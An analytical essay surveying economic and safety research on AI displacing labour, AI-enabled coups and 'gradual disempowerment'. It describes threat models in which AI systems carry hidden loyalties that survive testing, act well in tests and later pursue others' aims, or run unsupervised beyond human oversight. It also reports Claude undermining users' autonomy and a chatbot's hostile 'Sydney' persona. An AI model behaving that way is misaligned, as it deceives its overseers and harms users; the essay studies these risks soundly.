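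Myerson therefore suggests taxing AI to subsidize human education, because people will invest less in learning if employers pay less for human intelligence. Firms may underinvest too, since an employee with new skills can demand higher pay and a machine cannot. The subsidies would matter most in communities that lose so many jobs that children grow up without working adults to imitate. He also considers how to encourage higher safety standards without formal regulation, and argues that the countries that adopt AI first most need to be cautious. Higher safety standards might also reduce the danger from misaligned systems, but education subsidies would do little about it.

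Myerson describes all predictions of AI's social impact, including his own, as informed speculation. The prediction about networkers is open to doubt. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable, although it also finds that AI's need for computing power has magnified the concentration of capital. And replacing middle managers need not make citizens weaker. In *AI and democracy* (2026), Lionel Page sketches a hopeful scenario in which AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally, so that ordinary people can check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. He also describes a darker scenario that resembles Orwell's *1984*. The hopeful one depends on institutions that AI doesn't provide, since a citizen who can prove that a minister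 lied still needs an election or a court to do anything about it.

### Taking power without accomplices

Safety researchers have supplied much of what is missing from Acemoglu's fourth step. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state. They begin by noting that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers willing to shoot and officials willing to carry out orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their forces did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days.

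AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials would make that cooperation unnecessary. Davidson and colleagues worry that a political or military leader could replace people with systems loyal to the leader personally. Insiders at an AI company could also give its systems a hidden loyalty that survived testing and remained when the army or the civil service used them. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and use their advantage in areas such as strategy, persuasion and cyber operations to gain power until nobody could resist them.

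Suppose that a coup needs 1,000 people and that each has a 1% chance of refusing or exposing the plan. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses or exposes it is about one in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to ten, the chance rises to about 90%. Real people do not decide independently, since many will join a coup once it looks likely to succeed, and a coup can survive a few refusals. The need for many participants is therefore weaker protection than this calculation implies, but it is still some protection, and an obedient machine army would remove it.

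One group would also need to get well ahead of everyone else, or its rivals would have similar systems. *Extreme power concentration*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, says one developer could gain a huge advantage if AI takes over AI development and progress then accelerates rapidly. 80,000 Hours tells readers who are well placed to work on the problem that doing so is probably their best option. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, offered up to $4 million in October 2024 for projects to reduce AI-driven power concentration. Concern about power concentration is therefore not limited to economists or to people who doubt that AGI is possible.

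Acemoglu and the three safety researchers agree that the remedy has to include limits on the operator, but they disagree about competition. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their most capable systems with several independent parties, and governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no group can overpower the rest. Acemoglu expects competing companies to be more ruthless. Both could be right, because they have different harms in mind. Two equally strong companies may prevent each other from taking over the state while both manipulate voters or hold down wages.

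They also disagree about what engineers can contribute. Acemoglu dismisses guardrails because the owner can ignore them. Davidson and colleagues want rules requiring AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and audits for hidden loyalties. A company could remove such a rule from its own models, so Acemoglu's objection is a good one if nobody outside can check. The owner can no longer ignore the rule in private if outsiders can inspect the systems and have the authority to act on what they find. The technical measure therefore depends on the kind of institution Acemoglu asks for.

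Hidden loyalties make it hard to keep his problem "quite separate and distinct" from alignment. An army might buy AI systems that secretly answer to an executive at the supplier. The systems would be doing what the executive intended, but from the army's point of view they would be misaligned, because they would behave well in tests and later pursue someone else's aims. An auditor who found such behavior might not be able to tell whether a person had put it there or it had emerged in training. Methods for detecting one would help detect the other.

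Reducing one danger can also increase the other. A person planning a coup needs AI systems that reliably follow instructions, so progress in making AI obey whoever is in charge could make a coup easier. Davidson and colleagues propose systems that follow legitimate instructions and refuse others, which requires somebody to decide what counts as legitimate.

### What would count as a catastrophe

Acemoglu describes two different outcomes. In one, Corporation X enslaves people, which would be a catastrophe. In the other, it unintentionally makes democracy work less well, as he thinks social media has done. That harm is serious, but citizens can still vote for a government that promises to undo it. The second outcome is easier to believe because it needs only an ordinary company pursuing profits. It is also milder, and it rivals an AI takeover only if citizens eventually lose the ability to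 reverse it. Acemoglu cares a great deal about democracy in its own right, and he discussed his latest book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy*, in Bloomberg's *A Nobel-Winning Economist Has a Warning for Democrats*.

Myerson worries that political institutions will decay as a few people come to direct most of the world's large organizations. He also worries that society will have less human intelligence because learning no longer pays, a loss the others scarcely discuss. It is unclear how bad this would get. Countries have rebuilt local government and schools after neglecting them, but that would be harder if the people who approve the funding no longer needed educated workers or local support.

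Davidson and colleagues are concerned with a small group taking control of the state. This is as grave as an AI takeover because it might be permanent. Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, the army changed sides, or the economy did so badly that the ruler had to make concessions. A machine army need not grow old or change sides, and an automated economy could pay for it without the population's help. People under such a regime might have no more chance of removing it than of removing a misaligned superintelligence. They would at least be alive, and a later ruler might treat them better, but their survival would depend on what the ruler wanted, since a ruler who needed nothing from them would have little practical reason to feed them.

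That ruler's position might not be secure either. *All Watched Over* (2026) asks whether the AI itself or the company that owns the data center would rule the "country of geniuses", and treats concentrated power in the hands of either as a possible "default path". A human usurper's rule could lead to rule by the AI, because replacing soldiers and officials with machines would remove the people best placed to stop the machines.

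## The reply that replacing human labor is itself a danger

A ruler may replace soldiers with machines to escape depending on them, while an employer who replaces clerks usually just wants lower costs. But if enough employers do it, most people could end up with nothing to offer that anyone powerful needs, even if nobody planned it. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), by Anton Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, gave economists a starting point by calling AI a form of "worker-replacing technological progress". Such machines add to the supply of labor, so they compete with workers instead of serving as their tools.

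The earlier example used the textbook equation Y = K^0.4 · L^0.6. With 100 units each of capital and labor, workers received 60 and owners 40, and adding AI as capital raised wages. Suppose instead that firms add 100 machine workers, each as good as a person. Output rises to 151.6, but people's total pay falls from 60 to 45.5. The machines' owners receive 45.5, and the owners of ordinary capital receive 60.6. That higher return encourages investment, and once investors have doubled the capital stock, output is 200 and people's pay is back at 60, which is now 30% of income instead of 60%.

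Before the new investment arrives, people have lost 14.5 while output has grown by 51.6, so the winners could compensate them and still come out far ahead. Korinek and Stiglitz mainly ask whether this can happen. They find that under plausible conditions a government could tax the winners without discouraging production, even if machines came to dominate human labor. They also speculate about how to save humanity from a "Malthusian destiny", in which incomes sink toward the minimum needed to survive. All of this assumes the government still wants to collect the taxes on workers' behalf.

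### How people stop being essential

Restrepo's argument starts by distinguishing "bottleneck" from "supplementary" work and ends with an equation for an economy with AGI, in which computing power and human skill add together. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless the supply of that work also grows or its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, science, logistics and national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else expands, without becoming ruinously expensive. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging and possibly academic economics as examples.

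He then shows that computers eventually come to do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. An example with invented numbers illustrates this. An economy has 100 people, who each do one unit of either farming or nursing, and each unit of output takes one unit of each. Without computers, 50 people farm and 50 nurse, so output is 50, or 0.5 per person.

Computers then learn to farm. Everybody moves into nursing, output doubles to 100 and each person earns 1. Extra computing power is now worthless, because only people can nurse and all of them already do. A nurses' strike would stop the economy.

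Finally, computers learn to nurse. A unit of farming takes 10 units of computing power and a unit of nursing takes 40. With Q units of computing power in total, and people still doing 100 units of the nursing, output has to satisfy

10 · Y + 40 · (Y − 100) = Q

which gives

Y = (Q + 4,000) ÷ 50

This holds as long as Q is at least 1,000, which is enough computing power for the farming. The 4,000 is the computing power the nurses save by doing the work themselves. Each nurse adds 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8, to output, and so earns 0.8, however large Q becomes. People stay in nursing because their work saves more computing power there than it would in farming.

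Pay in this economy is higher than it was before computers, but it no longer rises with output, and nurses have lost the premium they earned while computers could not replace them. Doubling the number of computers used to either make people's work more valuable or fail to raise output. Now it raises output, and the extra output goes to whoever owns the computers.

People in supplementary jobs do no better. Restrepo finds that they earn less than it would cost to do their work by computer, because otherwise somebody would automate it. Firms leave the work to people because so many are available that machines aren't worth the expense. He thinks such jobs could offer familiar and meaningful work, but not growing pay. His list of bottlenecks also includes policing, so in this economy computers would eventually do most of the policing. Researchers who study AI-enabled coups worry about this change,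 but Restrepo mentions policing only as an example of work that growth depends on.

The transition is more painful when automation is held back by missing software than by scarce computing power. When computing power is scarce, firms automate a job only once they can spare enough of it, so workers leave gradually and total wages rise. But if computing power is plentiful and the software is missing, a breakthrough can automate a job suddenly. Pay then drops at once for people who have no other work to move to, as it did for the nurses.

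### What remains of the labor share

The same result is simpler if everything people contribute counts as 1 and Q measures computing power in the same units. Output is then 1 + Q, people's pay is 1, and

labor share = 1 ÷ (1 + Q)

| Computing power (Q) | Output | People's pay | Labor share | Output lost if half of all workers quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 5% |
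| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.5% |

Wages never fall in this table, but people lose the ability to cause disruption by stopping work. Restrepo ends his chapter by observing that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

The labor share in the table's top row is roughly what Americans were long used to, but the row does not describe the economy they lived in. When people and machines need each other, output falls to zero if all workers quit, even if workers were receiving only 60% of it. When their contributions add up instead, output falls by 60% and the machines produce the rest. The labor share is therefore a fair measure of workers' economic leverage only once machines can do all the bottleneck work. Until then, it understates how much output workers could withhold.

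### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

Economists have a standard reason to doubt that machines could make people useless. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time away from her legal work. She has a comparative advantage in law, the secretary has one in typing, and both gain. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can gain from trade in the same way, even if one of them is better at producing everything.

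The secretary's job depends on the fact that the lawyer can't be copied. An employer can run another copy of an AI, so the AI doesn't need to give up more valuable work to write pages that a person could write. Suppose that one copy writes 1,000 pages a day and uses $5 of computing power, or half a cent per page. A person who writes 10 equally good pages a day saves the employer 5 cents, so nobody will pay that person more than 5 cents a day to write.

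Ricardo's principle still holds here. People should do the work that is most expensive to do by machine, and if replacing one carer with a robot costs $300 a day, a carer can earn up to $300 a day. The principle guarantees that there is something worth doing, but not that it pays enough to live on. The maximum wage also depends on the price of computing power. If other uses bid that price up until the copy costs $5,000 a day to run, the writer's maximum rises to $50. Restrepo can therefore argue that AGI leaves human skill valuable, because every hour a person works frees computing power for something else.

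He also thinks economists misremember Ricardo. The original example implies that at least one of the two countries specializes. If the other is big enough, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative prices. With enough computing power, AI would be the big country, and people could trade with it but would have to sell at its prices.

### Poverty and irrelevance

Unlike the writer on 5 cents a day, the workers in the table are not poor. They earn as much in the last row as in the first, but by the last row almost nothing depends on them. Poverty and a lack of leverage can occur separately. Coal miners a century ago were often poor, yet they could bring a country's railways to a halt. People living comfortably on government checks might have no way to object if the checks stopped.

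Korinek and Stiglitz are concerned with poverty and inequality, as are Korinek and Suh in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. Their simulated economy starts with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labor, and machines can do 61% of tasks. Workers are scarce in the other 39%, so they earn much more than machines do. If machines could do 82% of tasks, the same amount of capital would supply as much work per task as people supply in the remaining 18%. With any further automation, there are more workers than the human-only tasks require, and the extra workers have to compete with machines, which removes the premium that all workers earn over machines. With the paper's starting values, pay falls to little more than a third of its original level.

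Investment pushes wages up instead, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes the model as a race between automation and capital accumulation. If AI takes over every task within five years, wages collapse after about three. If that takes twenty years, wages grow slightly before collapsing, and the economy eventually grows at 18% a year. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves many hard ones, and wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, too late for people who need the income sooner. Korinek and Suh also find that if AI speeds up research enough, wages rise again while the labor share keeps falling. That would relieve poverty, but human labor would still become less important to the economy.

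This seems to contradict Restrepo's conclusion that workers as a group will earn at least as much as before AGI. The difference is in who owns the other things workers need. Restrepo's argument relies on a zone without AGI, but in Korinek and Suh's economy that zone would have to rent its buildings and machines from owners who can now earn about three times as much elsewhere. People there would be fine if they owned their share of the capital, but not if they owned only their labor. Restrepo grants that scarce resources could undermine his guarantee, but he expects AGI to help increase the supply of some, such as land and energy.

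Less drastic automation could well raise wages. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) note that the average wage is the labor share multiplied by output per worker. Automation lowers the share but raises output. They estimate that in all twelve rich countries they studied, the effect of higher output on wages is currently larger than the effect of the lower share. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labor share raises the average wage by about 2.4%, and they attribute 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. They assume competitive markets. If the share fell because dominant firms could charge more, wages would fall instead. The result also cannot hold at full automation, because in their equation a labor share of zero means a wage of zero.

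Autor and Kausik also consider irrelevance. They warn of political dangers if workers own little of the capital, and compare the situation to that of countries that depend on mineral wealth. Restrepo is more concerned with irrelevance than with poverty, but he describes irrelevance as a loss of meaning and does not discuss what happens to people's bargaining power. Work has let people feel that their efforts improve society, and he argues that AGI would break that connection.

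The blogger jesswhittles begins *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* with a US senator whom people on Twitter mocked for suggesting to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Altman might have been thinking of jobs when he called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence. But if AI replaced nearly all human work, jesswhittles argues, people might become so irrelevant that they had little control over the resources they need to survive. A universal basic income would give them money within the current system but no power in it. The post therefore suggests asking which jobs people should keep for humanity's sake, for instance in politics and infrastructure, instead of how to protect people's current jobs.

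Cash payments also don't give people the leverage of a worker with two job offers, who can ask for more money or better hours. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote an essay by Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy. Sperling wants governments to spend the gains from AI on creating jobs in care, education and public services, because "tighter job markets give workers options". But a government that pays for these jobs would not depend on the workers as a factory owner does, because it could close the program.

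### Doubts about full automation

In a comment under the post on job displacement, a reader objected that nobody can list everything the human mind might do. The reader pointed out that nobody could program 500 years ago, and argued that once machines can do everything people do today, people will use them to find new things to do. Historically this has been a good argument. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs consist of old abilities in new combinations. Writing instructions for a chatbot was a new job, but it involves deciding what one wants, drafting, reading and judging the result. If machines have all of those basic abilities, they can do the new job as soon as somebody invents it. The reply holds only if developers have automated all the basic abilities, which Korinek and Suh treat as one possibility among several.

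People may also prefer human workers, but Restrepo doubts that this will protect many jobs. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human one. He treats the human touch as something a machine could make up for with enough extra computing power. That is plausible for medicine, where patients want to get well, but less plausible where people value the fact that a person did it, as at a live concert or a confession.

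Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to reserve for people, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, enough such jobs keep labor scarce, so wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible. Some of these jobs would give people much more leverage over the government than others. A million human musicians might earn a good living, but the government would barely be affected if they stopped working. Although far fewer people would work as judges and lawmakers, they could refuse the government's orders.

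### A collapse of wages without politics

One critic used Korinek and Suh's paper to illustrate what is wrong with economists' work on AGI, because wages collapse in it but the political order stays the same. If most people could no longer earn enough to live on, a real society might break down, and then the forecasts of output would be wrong too.

Korinek and Suh's model can't produce a social breakdown because it has no poor people. A single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital. With the starting values, its income rises from about 2.1 to 2.8 by the time automation has removed the whole wage premium, so it has no reason to revolt. In an extension, workers differ in skill, and a shrinking fraction of superstars earns more and more while everyone else's skills lose their value. But the extension doesn't include voting, strikes or riots by that majority.

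In their defense, they set out to study wages and output, and they name policy and a fuller account of distribution as next steps. The omission matters more when they discuss slowing automation. In the twenty-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would let automation run for about fourteen years and then hold it back. Wages would keep rising, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had. They do not explain why a government would keep making that sacrifice for workers it could easily replace, or how it would resist rival countries that did not.

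### Displacement in late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts American workers' share of output at 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. By a Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits were 49.6% of total domestic income. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), this year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers get less than half.

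Most of the decline in labor's share of income came before generative AI. Autor and Kausik cite figures showing that the share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and economists have also blamed globalization, weaker unions, dominant firms and an aging population. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that average hourly pay rose 0.7% over the past year after inflation. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter while hours worked did not change, but over the whole year it grew by 2.4%, close to its long-run average of 2.2%.

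The best evidence that AI is displacing people is about young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines were largest where AI does tasks instead of helping people do them.

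The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and accounted for higher interest rates and remote work, but it shrank when they accounted for education. Some of the trends started before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

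Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same damage in government survey data and found little. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate had not increased significantly over time either. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a restaurant manager is missing from the payroll of an exposed occupation but is not unemployed.

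A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Irwin and Brown describe, fits that explanation. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic growth had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think employers are holding back on hiring more than they are laying people off, but they caution that interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap.

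Other analysts disagree about whether AI has had a measurable effect. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, cites contrary evidence from the Financial Times. Annual productivity growth in the three American industries that use AI most has risen from 2.2% to 5.0% since 2022, and a Goldman Sachs analysis found that unemployment was rising with exposure to AI in several fields outside technology. The productivity figures may partly reflect firms employing fewer people rather than producing much more.

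So far, displacement looks modest and uneven, and it differs from what the models describe. In Restrepo's model, and in Korinek and Suh's, everyone who wants to work has a job, and automation affects wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have changed how many people they hire but not base pay. Young people may therefore lose their chance to gain experience long before average wages fall.

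Steady employment and wages are also a poor guide to how close people are to becoming irrelevant. In the example of farming and nursing, people earned more than ever, and received all of the economy's income, just before computers learned to nurse. Neither employment nor wages would have shown any sign of trouble until that last bottleneck was gone.

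## How gradual disempowerment combines the two views

Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and religions and political movements need followers who live long enough to recruit others. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people as well as they do mainly because they depend on them in these ways. If AI ended that dependence in the economy, the state and culture at about the same time, humanity could permanently lose its influence over all three, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

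The argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly produce what people want today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and by supplying the work and thought that the systems depend on.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
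4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

Safety researchers normally use "alignment" for AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues also use it for societies, and define it as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They claim only that some mechanisms keep societies roughly aligned with what people want, and that AI threatens those mechanisms. They don't claim that present societies are just or satisfy everyone.

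Some of the mechanisms are explicit, such as voting, strikes, boycotts and donations to causes. The implicit ones take no effort and need no goodwill. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, sailors and baristas want wages, and has money because an employer wants the customer's work. Governments that want a modern economy have a reason to build schools, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Cultural movements have a similar limit, because one that persuades its members to stop eating will die out with them. It could survive, though, if AI systems could spread its ideas and act on them.

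The implicit mechanisms are easy to overlook and hard to measure because nobody has lived in a society without them. No country has had machines that could do all its work, so historians can estimate how much influence people would keep only from partial comparisons, such as states that live on oil revenue.

### From competition to powerlessness

The economic part of the argument starts with the pressure on competing firms to stop checking their AI's decisions. Suppose that firms in an industry earn a profit of 5% on their costs, and one of them pays people to check every decision its AI makes, which raises its costs by 10%. At the market price it now loses money, so it has to drop the checks or close. The checks might save more than they cost while the AI still makes expensive mistakes, but they become harder to justify as the AI improves. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to give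 AI control of investment, purchasing and hiring, until the work is too fast and complicated for anyone to oversee.

Other pressures would speed this up. A firm can copy a good AI system as fast as it can rent computers, whereas a good engineer takes years to train. Employers owe human workers a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but few comparable rules apply to AI. And if students expect AI to do accountants' work, fewer of them study accounting, so firms find fewer good accountants and switch to AI sooner.

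Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, think people will first lose out to other people who use AI. People working with AI might produce work that reflects human values less well than unaided work does, but still win because they are faster or more capable. The concern comes from a study of conversations with Claude. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, reports that Claude sometimes undermined users' autonomy in those conversations.

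*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, perhaps better off than ever, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. For example, people might own 99% of all capital, while organizations that take no instructions from any living person, like the philanthropist's foundation, own the other 1%. Suppose capital earns 20% a year. People spend a quarter of their earnings and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows by 15% a year, while the organizations reinvest everything and grow by 20%. After about 108 years, each group owns half. By then people are more than three million times richer, but most new investment goes to projects that no person chose.

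In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. This could happen if AI-run firms outbid them for land, energy or raw materials. Suppose a family spends 1% of its income on renting the land that grows its food. Its income rises tenfold, but firms that want the land for solar panels bid up the rent 2,000-fold. The rent is now twice the family's income. Entertainment and medicines could be almost free in the same economy, because they depend mostly on thinking, which AI would make cheap. Markets might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people need.

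The two examples make different assumptions. People become relatively powerless if some capital escapes their control and grows faster than theirs. They go hungry only if something essential is also scarce and governments let the highest bidder have it. Hunger is therefore less likely than relative powerlessness, and a government that wanted to prevent it could reserve some farmland.

Losing influence isn't necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. It points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. The owners of half the world's capital might still be able to vote to tax the other half or break it up, though that depends on the state.

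### How trouble in one system reaches the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections people often expect to keep institutions in check can also do harm. Governments regulate markets, the press criticizes governments, and voters replace them. But for decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape both legislation and public opinion. A company that profits from replacing people with AI could do the same, and would have more money for it as it replaced more people.

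*Gradual Disempowerment* also warns that solving a problem in one system can shift the burden to another. If AI takes people's jobs, the state can tax AI and pay everyone an income. That deals with the poverty but leaves people wholly dependent on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read and say. Giving voters more direct control over the state would guard against that but leave the state more exposed to whatever AI has persuaded voters to believe.

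*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the worry that governments may lose their reasons to look after citizens, and proposes taxing the use of AI before that happens. Passing a tax early makes sense, because voters have more influence now. But a later government that had lost those reasons could repeal the tax or spend the revenue on something else, so the tax would also need protection.

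Culture could change in ways that nobody intends. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became moody and hostile and called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could make Llama 3.1, another company's model, behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but the case shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people.

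Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who studied AI-enabled coups, asked why the three systems wouldn't keep one another on course, given that they start out serving people fairly well. This is a good objection, because if the connections between the systems work the same way whether or not they benefit people, they should strengthen good tendencies as readily as bad ones. Something else has to push the systems in a bad direction, and in the paper that push comes from the everyday advantages of using AI. Companies want profits, governments want to keep up with rival governments, and some people want others to stop disapproving of their relationships with chatbots. The connections only determine how far the effects spread.

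### What comes from each side

Korinek's work also covers the economic half of this, in which machines replace workers instead of assisting them. Collins also lists as a precursor "The Turing Trap" (2022), an essay by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on how AI that imitates people reduces their bargaining power. Economics also explains why nobody stops automating, since any firm that refuses loses business to one that doesn't.

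Gradual disempowerment takes its concern with humanity as a whole and its fear of an irreversible mistake from AI safety. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like", which Collins puts first on the list, described a slow loss of control. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagined companies that automated their operations and preferred to deal with other automated companies. Eventually these companies could get everything they needed from one another and had no commercial reason to protect people.

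Gradual disempowerment differs from both of the views it combines. In the usual safety scenario, an AI system has a goal of its own and deceives people to reach it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that Kulveit's scenario doesn't require AI systems to be misaligned, disobey, revolt or conspire with each other. In economists' models, owners gain what workers lose, but in this scenario the owners may lose too. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, compares them to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people.

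According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen replied that people will own the AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz thinks this is often false, because owners will deliberately give their systems independence. He proposes adding a seventh claim, that AI is more efficient when it acts without supervision, so anyone who insists on supervising it falls behind. The addition is useful because the original six claims don't explain how an owner loses control of property that works as intended.

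### Would aligned AI prevent it?

The most detailed criticism is in Davidson's rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that most citizens could lose their influence once nobody needs their work. But he thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with a small group in charge, so the paper describes a new route to a familiar danger.

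He asks how the owners would be disempowered if their AI served them well. People would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them as venture capitalists do today. If AI systems earned wages, anyone could make more copies, pushing those wages down to roughly the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. This would protect only some people, since most own little capital. The leaders of the main AI companies and countries would have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them if their rivalry was heading for disaster. There are only a few dozen such leaders and they deal with one another repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier.

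Davidson guesses that a scenario in which everybody loses power even though researchers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. His estimate covers only the purest form of that scenario. A co-author of the paper objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the leading ones. Davidson agreed and qualified his summary.

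Kulveit replied in a comment on the post that they meant different things by "aligned". He agrees that the danger disappears if an aligned AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. But he thinks the danger remains if "aligned" only means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. This second meaning is close to Christiano's definition of intent alignment, and it is what most engineers are trying to achieve.

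The disagreement is clearest in Kulveit's example of AI that works for the US government. If the AI is loyal to the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects officials and citizens to fight that. If it is loyal to the state and its rules, no individual has much power over it, and the officials nominally in charge end up approving whatever it recommends. Similarly, Britain's tax authority still collects money in the monarch's name, although monarchs have lost almost all the say they once had in how it is spent.

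Another commenter thought the British example proved the opposite, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, a revolution deposed James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered these events. If AI followed that pattern, its rise would look more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The commenter did allow that persuasive writers sometimes convinced kings and aristocrats to give up power, which is closer to Kulveit's account of culture.

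Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice what was happening and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. Part of the answer is that safeguards against dictatorship also make it hard for any one official to change the goals. A minister who redirected the tax authority's AI for personal ends would be breaking the law. But a legislature could change the goals openly, so people would keep their influence for as long as they could act together. Kulveit's example shows how individual officials could become irrelevant, but not that a legislature would.

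Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people to remain the customers, so AI companies would have to make what people like. He also expects harmful ideas to lose appeal, because people who adopted them would visibly do badly. Kulveit replied that whoever produces most of the culture shapes what customers want, an argument he made again in the essay on economists. For example, Kulveit thinks Elon Musk's opinions are partly shaped by anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with less than a ten-millionth of Musk's wealth. Davidson pointed out that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. But people also own the companies that produce clickbait, and that hasn't made those companies care whether it is good for readers.

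### Truthful advice and expensive safety

Davidson's best counterargument to his own position is that customers may prefer AI that flatters them and defends their politics to truthful advisers. Companies might then stop selling truthful AI, particularly if its answers reflect badly on them, and come to believe their own reassurances. A few people would still want the truth, but they might own less than 1% of the world's wealth. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected. He still doubts that the pressure against truth would be strong enough, because AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. This is plausible for engineering and accounting, where mistakes soon become obvious, but less so for warnings about the distant future, which nobody can check in time.

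Leaders might also choose to give up control. A co-author of the paper said some would accept a bargain in which they get a hundred years of wealth and power, and then their AI does as it pleases. Davidson thought this could happen only if the AI was misaligned, since an aligned successor would keep serving the leader's interests. The co-author replied that it requires only a leader who cares more about the present than the future. Each such bargain also puts pressure on other leaders, because those who refuse may lose to rivals who accept.

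The co-author's main objection was that safe AI may perform much worse than unsafe AI. The firm with a 5% profit and a 10% bill for checking decisions faces the same problem. Its engineers may know how to build an AI that serves people faithfully, but the firm can't afford to use one while its rivals use something cheaper. This is the clearest case in which the paper combines the two views. The AI systems are misaligned, as safety researchers fear, and people use them anyway because of competition, a reason economists would recognize.

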